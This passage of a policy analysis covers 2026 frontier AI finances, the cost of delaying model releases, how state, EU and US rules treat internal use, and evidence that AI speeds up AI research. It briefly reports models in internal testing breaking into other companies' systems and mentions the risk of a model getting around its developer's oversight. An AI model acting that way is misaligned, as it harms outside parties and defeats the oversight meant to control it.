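| Adjusted operating result, July to September 2026 | −$10.9bn | about +$2.5bn |
| Spending on computing | about $50bn committed for 2026 | $8.9bn in the first half of 2026 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the companies treat sales through partners differently. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic reports the full amount the customer pays, whereas OpenAI reports just the portion it receives from some such deals (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted results also leave out some costs, such as pay in shares. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million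 in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of computing bought on short contracts.

Anthropic has received far more money from investors than from customers, with $110.8 billion of financing and $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. It has spent little of the investors' money. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, reports that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

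OpenAI depends on investors to keep running. In 2025, its revenue covered 38% of its $34 billion in costs, according to the audited figures in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered about 48% of costs on the adjusted measure.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both rapidly increasing their spending on computing. OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went to serving customers and most of it went to research. If research took two thirds, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research computing in six months. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates that it spent $4.1 billion in all of 2025, so its yearly rate also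 roughly tripled.

Anthropic's bills will get much larger. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third-quarter pace, a year's sales would come to about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due.

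### A worked example

A simple formula gives the sales that a company loses through a delay:

revenue lost = yearly revenue × share added by the new model × months of delay / 12

Anthropic's yearly revenue is about $68 billion. Nobody outside the company knows what share a new model adds, but the third quarter gives a rough upper limit. Revenue was $5.4 billion higher than in the second quarter, and if Fable 5, which went on sale in June, had caused all of that growth, it would account for 32% of third-quarter revenue. It can't have caused all of it, because revenue had grown even faster in the second quarter, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public and sold Fable 5 for three weeks at most.

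With a share of 20%, a three-month delay costs

$68bn × 0.20 × 3/12 = $3.4bn.

The loss to research is a little smaller than the lost revenue, because the company doesn't spend money on computing to serve sales it hasn't made. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 18 cents on computing to serve each dollar of sales. Subtracting that cost leaves a loss of about $2.8 billion.

If two thirds of the $70 billion due in the next 12 months pays for research, the research computing budget is about $47 billion. Losing $2.8 billion would shrink it by 5.9%.

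Turning that into time requires a growth rate. If computing triples each year, it multiplies by 3^t in t years. A company whose budget is smaller by a fraction x reaches any given level later by

t = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln 3 years.

A 5% smaller budget puts the company 17 days behind, and a 5.9% smaller one puts it 20 days behind. The next table shows the same calculation for other delays and shares.

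| Share added by the new model | Delay | Revenue lost | Cut in research computing | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | $1.7bn | 3.0% | 10 days |
| 20% | 1 month | $1.1bn | 2.0% | 7 days |
| 20% | 3 months | $3.4bn | 5.9% | 20 days |
| 20% | 6 months | $6.8bn | 11.9% | 42 days |
| 32% | 3 months | $5.4bn | 9.5% | 33 days |

In every row, the developer loses much less time than the public. It loses less than a quarter as much at a share of 20% or lower, and a little over a third as much at 32%. With revenue and research spending at their first-half rates, the three-month delay at a 20% share sets the developer back 39 days instead of 20, because research spending was then much smaller relative to sales. Slower growth in computing also lengthens the setback, because the developer needs longer to make up the same shortfall. If computing only doubled each year, the 5.9% cut would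 set it back 32 days. Anthropic's total computing expense more than tripled, from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, the setback would be 17 days.

AI capability depends on better methods as well as growth in computing. Companies find many of those methods by running experiments on the same chips they use for training. Final training runs take up a minority of research computing at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, as they do at OpenAI (Epoch AI, *R&D vs training compute*). A developer short of money could therefore cut experiments to protect its next big training run. The next model would arrive on time, but the lost experiments would hold back later ones.

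If Anthropic held back every model for three months, its research budget would stay about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, and its computing would stay about 20 days behind. Unlike the loss from repeated delays to training, these gaps would not grow with each model.

### Why the developer may lose no computing at all

The example assumes that Anthropic cuts research by a dollar for every dollar of sales it loses, but the company probably wouldn't have to. The $2.8 billion is about 2% of the cash it held at the end of June. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

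Anthropic would also find it hard to cut its computing quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven of its computing contracts to $630 billion, 70% of which is non-cancellable. Anthropic has to pay for the chips whether or not customers use them. In the months after a delay, it would have less cash than planned but the same number of chips. Fewer customers would be using them, which could temporarily leave more computing for research.

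Lower sales could still make it harder for a developer to sign its next contracts, but lenders care about many years of payments, and a few months' sales of one model change those very little. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Banks, insurers and credit funds appear willing to lend against a developer's promise of long-term payments, at least where an established supplier such as Google or Broadcom shares the risk.

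The months when Anthropic withheld Mythos offer a partial test. Its revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, and in late May it raised $65 billion while its best model was still not on general sale. Neither fact proves that the delay cost it nothing. Anthropic might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, and investors may have paid more *because* the company had shown them a model too dangerous to release. But the delay plainly didn't leave Anthropic short of money. The company did lack chips, and a company that can't serve all its existing customers gains less from an earlier release than the formula suggests.

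OpenAI is less able to absorb a delay, although its recent one was short. Assuming yearly revenue of $50 billion and again a 20% share, the 27-day wait for Astra's limited release cost about $740 million. This equals 1.5% of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, or five days of growth.

Even 20% may be too high for Astra. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) that OpenAI's annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of September and had not risen by the end of November. Astra was on sale throughout those two months. But OpenAI had cut its prices, so people may have used its models more while paying about the same.

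### When the loss is far larger

In the formula, lost sales are temporary because customers wait and then buy. If some customers sign with a rival instead and never return, the company loses their revenue every year. If a three-month delay drove away customers who account for 5% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose $3.4 billion a year, the same amount as the one-time shortfall in the example. The loss would be larger in later years if those customers would have increased their spending.

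Revenue in 2026 suggests that customers switch quickly between AI developers, and in both directions. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter. In the third, OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50%, while Anthropic's slowed to 47%. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slowdown on a period when its models were weaker relative to others, citing people's dislike of several versions of Opus, Fable's problems over data retention and how impressive Astra was.

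A company that falls behind for a quarter can lose a good deal of growth, but it can win customers back with its next model, so a short delay is less likely to cause permanent losses. Large businesses that build a model into their own systems may be an exception, since changing supplier costs them more. Anthropic had 950 customers paying over $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 by the time of its filing. A company growing that fast loses more from a badly timed delay than an established company does, because so many buyers are choosing a supplier for the first time.

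Losing investors could set OpenAI back much more than losing customers. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI spends about $44 billion a year more than it earns. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the first $11 billion of that round covers about one quarter's adjusted loss. If investors stopped funding OpenAI and it had to halve its computing, the same formula gives a setback of ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63 of a year, which is more than seven months. A single delayed release is unlikely to make investors withdraw, but they might if a company seemed unable to release its best models at all.

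Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force a release. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide, and the company's legal form requires it to weigh its public purpose as well as profit. Shareholders can still sell, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money later.

Holding a model back indefinitely is the hardest case, because the lost revenue grows faster than the delay. Customers hardly notice at first that the public model is old, but more of them leave each month as rivals improve. Suppose Anthropic's monthly revenue fell by a further 3% of its present level each month. The loss would be about $170 million in the first month, $340 million in the second and $510 million in the third, a total of $1 billion. Over twelve months the total would be $13 billion, 13 times the three-month loss.

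Some staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models internal for good. Anthropic could afford this for a time. Its cash in June and the November share sale total as much as $213 billion, which would cover about three years of computing at $70 billion a year without any revenue. But its commitments total far more than that, so it would eventually need revenue or lenders who still had confidence in it.

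In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A company that believes this would value a new model more as a research tool than as a product. It would lose some income if the model's release were delayed, but a delay to internal use would threaten its business plan.

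### What rivals gain from a release

Delaying a release loses the developer revenue, but it also delays the help that competitors would get from the model. Once it is released, their researchers can pay for access and use it to write code, design experiments and analyse results. They can also copy it through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

To distil a model, a rival sends it a large number of questions and tasks, records the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. The rival starts from finished solutions, while the first developer may have needed long and expensive reinforcement learning to get a model that solves those tasks. But the rival needs a reasonably strong model to begin with, and it can learn only from the released model's outputs, which may not include the model's full reasoning. Distillation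 is therefore much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

*Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that both uses will bring more powerful AI sooner and shrink the leader's lead, but it gives no figures.

There is little evidence on the size of the effect. Epoch AI looked for one possible sign of it in company accounts. A developer that can learn from leading developers should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax did spend a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI considers three companies too few to draw a conclusion. The test also couldn't distinguish distillation from cheaper ways of learning, such as reading published papers.

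Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to have given Fable filters meant to block attempts to copy it or use it for frontier AI research. If these filters work, Anthropic can sell a model to nearly everyone while giving its rivals little help. It would then have less reason to delay a release to protect its lead.

The blocks probably work better against open requests than against disguised ones, since a rival's engineer fixing a slow data pipeline looks like any other software engineer. Distillation is also hard to spot when a copier spreads typical customer questions over many accounts. A block protects little if another company sells an equally good model without one.

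### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi and scored 158.2. Such comparisons are rough because Epoch AI's ranges of plausible scores overlap, running from 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi and from 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5.

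The four months are the time between one release and another, so they measure how far open models trail the public frontier. The gap to the internal frontier is those four months plus however long the leaders hold their models back. How a longer testing period would affect the followers depends on how they make progress.

Suppose followers match a new model L months after the leader finishes it if the leader releases it at once. Now let the leader wait d months, and let β be the part of that wait that the followers suffer too. They catch up

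L + βd months after the leader finishes the model,

which is L − (1 − β)d months after its release. With L at four months and d at three, followers who depend entirely on released models (β = 1) arrive seven months after the leader finished, still four months behind the public frontier. Followers who do all their own research (β = 0) arrive after four months as before, only one month after the release. If half the wait passes on to them, they arrive after five and a half months.

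If the leading companies all lengthen their testing periods and the open-weight lag stays at four months, followers probably depend heavily on what the leaders release. If the lag shrinks, followers are probably making progress on their own. Epoch AI's average covers too short a period to distinguish between these cases, and other things changed in that period, including the followers' access to chips.

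The effect of a delay depends heavily on β. If β is near 1, a three-month testing period slows the followers by almost three months and the leader by only days or weeks. If β is near 0, it slows no one much and brings the followers closer to the best model the public can buy.

### What rivals gain from a delay

While one company holds back its model, rivals can sell theirs to customers it might have had. Suppose half of the $3.4 billion that Anthropic loses in the worked example goes to OpenAI, its closest rival. After the cost of serving those customers, OpenAI has about $1.4 billion more, equal to 2.8% of its 2026 computing budget. If OpenAI spends all of this on computing, it reaches any given level about nine days sooner, while Anthropic falls at most 20 days behind.

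AI developers rent much of their computing capacity, so if a cautious company signs fewer contracts, a competitor can rent the same chips. The field as a whole then loses less computing than the company does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

A delay also gives rivals time to catch up. A company that finishes its model second but releases it first can win customers, investors' attention and usage data. That prospect puts pressure on the company that finished first to shorten its tests, and it may lead the rival to skip some of its own.

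Rivals learn more from a delay when the company is open about it. Anthropic's published test results for Mythos showed competitors what kind of model was possible, even though they couldn't use it. OpenAI revealed much less while it kept o1 secret. A company that wants to slow its rivals would therefore keep a delayed model secret, but secrecy would also prevent governments and the public from preparing for it.

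A delayed release probably affects close competitors and distant followers differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar strength, so each gains little from using another's model but a good deal from taking its customers. When one of them delays a release, the others probably speed up slightly. A developer several months behind has more to learn from the leader's outputs and is less likely to win the leader's best-paying customers, so the same delay probably slows it down.

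## Which steps existing rules hold up

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily chose most of the delays described so far. A law can require similar checks from every developer it covers, but the checks slow development only if training or internal use has to wait for them. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules that could delay release and so widen the gap between the models developers use internally and those available to the public. The legal texts mostly support this, but they address internal use more than the post suggests.

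| Rule | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No check | Summary of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | Public report by the day of release |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration | Same as SB 53, plus registration | Same as SB 53, plus registration |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign | Only if the company judges the risks acceptable | Only if the company judges the risks acceptable | Full risk assessment first |
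| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before |
| Company frameworks | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A very capable model could fall outside the law if its developer trained it with fewer operations.

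*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a new model internally, or send it to outside testers, before publishing the report.

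SB 53 sets no minimum testing period, and no official has to approve the report it requires. A system card is enough if it contains the required information. The leading developers already published system cards, so the law probably adds little to the time they take to release a model. It mainly stops companies in a hurry from skipping the report.

If Mythos was above the computing threshold, SB 53 required Anthropic's report by the model's limited release on 7 April 2026, 42 days into internal use. Anthropic published a system card for that release. It chose to keep Mythos from the general public, but its own policy did not require this, so SB 53 would not have prevented a general release on the same day.

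SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Staff can start using a model before the developer sends the summary. If a company filed one the day before it started using a new model, the state might receive no information about that model for three months.

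According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made these summaries confidential.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. A fine that small is unlikely to change a release date, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the attorney general might.

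### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law originally had more power over the early steps but lost most of it in revision. As introduced, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* would have required a company planning its first very large model to write and publish a safety protocol before training it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It defined "deploy" as using a model or making it available to others. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 dropped the ban but still treated a company's own use of a model as deployment.

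That version might have stopped a company from using a dangerous model in AI research. It made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model" and for evaluating "the frontier model or other frontier models". Only the evaluation exception mentioned other models, so using one model to develop its successor seems to have counted as deployment. A court could have disagreed. Hochul signed amendments replacing the text in March 2026, about a week after it was due to take effect.

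Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she had agreed on changes with the legislature by the time she signed it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act copies California's definition of "deploy" and drops the ban on unreasonable risk (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

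One provision of the amended act does apply to training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement lists only owners, addresses and contacts, and normally needs renewing every two years. The developer can file it long before a training run begins, so the rule should not cause any delay. The regulator can add reporting and publication requirements later, which could take more work.

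### What counts as deployment

Much of a law's effect on internal use depends on how it defines "deploy". For *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release.

Some texts mention internal use explicitly. The VET AI Act, a bill in the US Senate, defines a deployer as an entity that operates an AI system "for internal use or for use by a third party". Other texts, such as Colorado's AI Act, define deploying a system as using it, which could include use by the developer's own staff. In a Texas bill, to deploy means to "put into effect or commercialize". Apollo Research inferred from the "or" that a company can deploy a system without selling it.

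The finding is less helpful for slowing AI research than it sounds, because 15 of the 18 texts the primer lists in support were only proposals at the time, and some deal with other kinds of harm. In one of the primer's examples, a developer uses AI to assign tasks to its research engineers, and a Washington State bill against algorithmic discrimination might apply. The bill could make the company assign work more fairly, but it would not keep a dangerous model out of research. A Vermont bill came closer to doing that, since it would have required a risk assessment before deployment and test results after one, six and twelve months.

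The primer does not recommend reading existing laws broadly enough to cover internal use. The two state laws on catastrophic risk, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, have since made that reading much harder to support, because both define deployment as giving access to third parties. Where they regulate internal use, they do so in separate provisions with weaker duties.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

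The EU AI Act classifies models above 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk" by default, a threshold one-tenth of that in California and New York. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began a year later.

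A developer can meet its duties by following a code of practice. The code is voluntary, as its chairs emphasise in a statement on the Future of Life Institute website, and a developer may show compliance in other ways.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies, on paper, to every step. Companies that sign it may proceed with developing, using or releasing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must address them before continuing. A bad test result could therefore stop a training run or keep staff from using a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* doesn't mention this, and describes the EU requirements as conditions for deploying a model in the EU market.

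In practice, the code is much stricter about release. A company that signs does the following:

1. It defines measurable levels of capability and decides which safeguards each level requires.
2. It chooses points during development for lighter tests, which can be automatic. A point might be a certain amount of training computing or a change in who can use the model.
3. If these tests give cause for concern, it looks more closely or carries out a full risk assessment.
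4. It carries out a full assessment before the model goes on the EU market, whatever the earlier tests found.

The company also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to justify them to the EU's AI Office. Testing would hold up training only if the company's own criteria required it. When risks are too high, the code requires the company to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again, but it doesn't specifically mention stopping a training run. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must carry out the full process at major deployment decisions.

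The code is even designed to avoid delaying release. A company must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, but the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. Regulators should therefore learn much about internal use, though possibly months after it began.

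It is harder to tell whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never goes on the market, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The Act applies to AI systems "put into service", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes includes supplying a system for one's own use. It may also apply if a company based in the EU uses the system, or if someone uses its output there. But the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing or development before AI goes on sale or into service.

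The case for exemption seems particularly strong when an American company uses an unreleased model to build its successor. The definition of "putting into service" refers to an AI *system* rather than a model, and to use in the EU, and the company could plausibly describe the work as research and development. A model like Anthropic's Model 2 could therefore do a lot of AI research without clearly coming under the Act.

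### The companies' own frameworks

A company can choose which steps its safety framework blocks. METR (2025) published an example framework, based partly on the EU code, that triggers tests during both development and deployment.

OpenAI's alignment tests for Astra and Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos held up internal work directly, which SB 53's reporting duties don't do.

SB 53 gives such promises some legal force, because a large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait in its framework and then used a new model to improve later models on day 10, California could seek a penalty. The RAISE Act will work the same way.

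The frameworks are the current rules most likely to slow a developer, but they are also the easiest to escape because the company can change its own framework. Under both laws, it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could drop the wait, start using the model and explain afterwards. The threat of penalties may also lead companies to promise less, or to describe strict practices as experiments outside the framework.

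### The executive order and the restrictions of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

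Giving the government 30 days of access to a model delays its release only if those days extend past the end of the company's own tests. If the company's tests take 60 days and the government examines the model during the last 30, the public waits no longer than before. If the company submits the model only after finishing its tests, the wait grows to 90 days. In both cases, the company's staff can use the model throughout.

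The government went further in June than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch, and the models did not return until 1 July, 19 days later. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* describes the measure as a temporary restriction on foreign access. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

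These events show how a government can delay access without slowing development much, but they are imperfect examples of a testing delay because Anthropic had already tested Fable and put it on sale.

Little is known about what happened inside Anthropic during those 19 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* says, without giving evidence, that the controls may have delayed internal use of Fable but not development. They could have delayed internal use because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. If the order worked that way, some of Anthropic's foreign staff might have lost access while colleagues kept it.

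Indirect evidence suggests that development continued. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily by mid-July, so the company was probably training or refining it in June. Lost sales are also unlikely to have slowed research. If revenue stayed at its second-quarter rate and Fable and Mythos together added 20%, a 19-day withdrawal would cost about $480 million, less than half a percent of the cash Anthropic held at the end of June.

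The known restriction on OpenAI limited outside access to GPT-5.6. The company had the more capable Astra by early August, so it evidently kept developing models that summer. Either company might have moved a little faster without the restrictions, but no public evidence shows that it lost nearly as much as its customers did.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead, according to Captain Compliance. The events of June support his argument more for a lead in sales than for a lead in capability. Foreign companies could win customers while American models were unavailable, but Anthropic and OpenAI apparently kept building better models.

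### Whether rules should apply earlier

Rules tied to release are easier to enforce because anyone can see that a company has put a model on sale and check whether it has published the required report. Internal use is harder to see and has no obvious starting date. A few engineers may try a checkpoint during testing, then a team may adopt it, then the whole company. SB 53 applies some requirements to models that a company uses "extensively" without defining the word, so a developer can dispute when those requirements start to apply.

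Release also makes misuse by customers possible. Classifiers that block requests for help with weapons matter most once people outside the company can use the model, and the company can keep improving them before release while its staff continue their work. If customers are the main danger, a rule that holds up research causes delay with little benefit. Rules that apply earlier in development would also require officials to handle more trade secrets.

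But release rules do little about theft, misuse by employees or a model that misbehaves during internal use, which is why METR wanted earlier tests. They can also encourage secrecy. Under SB 53, a company that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a risk report on it, and the summaries it gives the state are confidential. If OpenAI and Anthropic decided to keep their best models internal, as some of their staff have suggested, the public could learn less about those models than about the weaker ones the companies release.

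*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a similar objection to making developers liable for substantial harm. Internal use rarely harms outsiders directly, so the threat of lawsuits could delay release without affecting internal work. This objection is less convincing for the accidents of 2026, when models being tested internally broke into other companies' systems, because those companies could at least have shown direct harm.

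*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes several US rules that apply to other industries before anything goes on sale. A laboratory needs a federal certificate before it can possess Ebola virus, and a manufacturer needs a permit to test a new pesticide before marketing it. A company test-marketing a new chemical can't exceed the quantity or the number of exposed people it reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. A permit for an AI model could likewise allow only certain staff or tasks at first.

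The comparison has limits because a developer may change a model every day, while an approved chemical stays the same. The regulator would need access to the company's computers to find out about changes, and would have to decide which ones required a new permit. Amodei's proposals would give the government power over training and internal deployment, and would also put outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither state law does.

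A smaller change would be to require companies to finish SB 53's internal-use assessment before they start using a new model extensively. The state would not need the power to reject the model. A review as short as the one Anthropic gave Mythos would slow research only a little.

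## How unreleased models speed up AI research, and what this means for takeoff

If a new model helps a company's staff build its successor before the public can use it, AI progress inside the company speeds up further progress without any customers being involved. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos for 105 days before the public could buy a model of its class. A test before general release could not have held back any help Mythos gave them during that time.

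Older models also speed up research, and anyone can buy access to those. In March 2026, an Anthropic researcher without Mythos would have used Opus 4.6, which customers also had, so the company's private advantage was only the difference between the two models. Most estimates of research speed-up compare working with AI to working without it, so they overstate what an unreleased model adds. But companies also have more computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that they use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as the public does, so they can do far more even with the same model.

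### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

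METR's published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate of about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on evidence it could not publish.

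AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI connects the 2024 acceleration in public models with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. METR therefore had to consider the causes of the new acceleration as well as its speed. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

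These figures give a rough estimate of the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8, and other causes account for 0.2. Without AI's contribution the pace would be 1.2, so the speed-up is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the pace rose to only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it rose to 3. The true speed-up is a little higher, because AI was already helping researchers somewhat before October 2025.

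METR also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

The evidence Anthropic redacted included estimates of how fast training methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had also planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

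Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August 2026, it publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times.

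The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a warning threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, almost four months after that date.

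### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on lines of code, regardless of quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If code and everything else matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of each, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding, the gain falls to √4, or two.

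In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April, so the poll is unusually direct evidence about an unreleased model, but it doesn't measure how much more Mythos helped than Opus 4.6 would have.

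Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for asking too few people and offering answers that were too coarse, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for the exact wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic's leaders for their own estimates, and suggested leaving such surveys out of future system cards if the company did not think they were very informative.

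Anthropic gives every model the same objective test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows a very large improvement at a task with a clear goal.

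Models are less reliable at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model's advice would avoid some mistakes but also give up many good choices.

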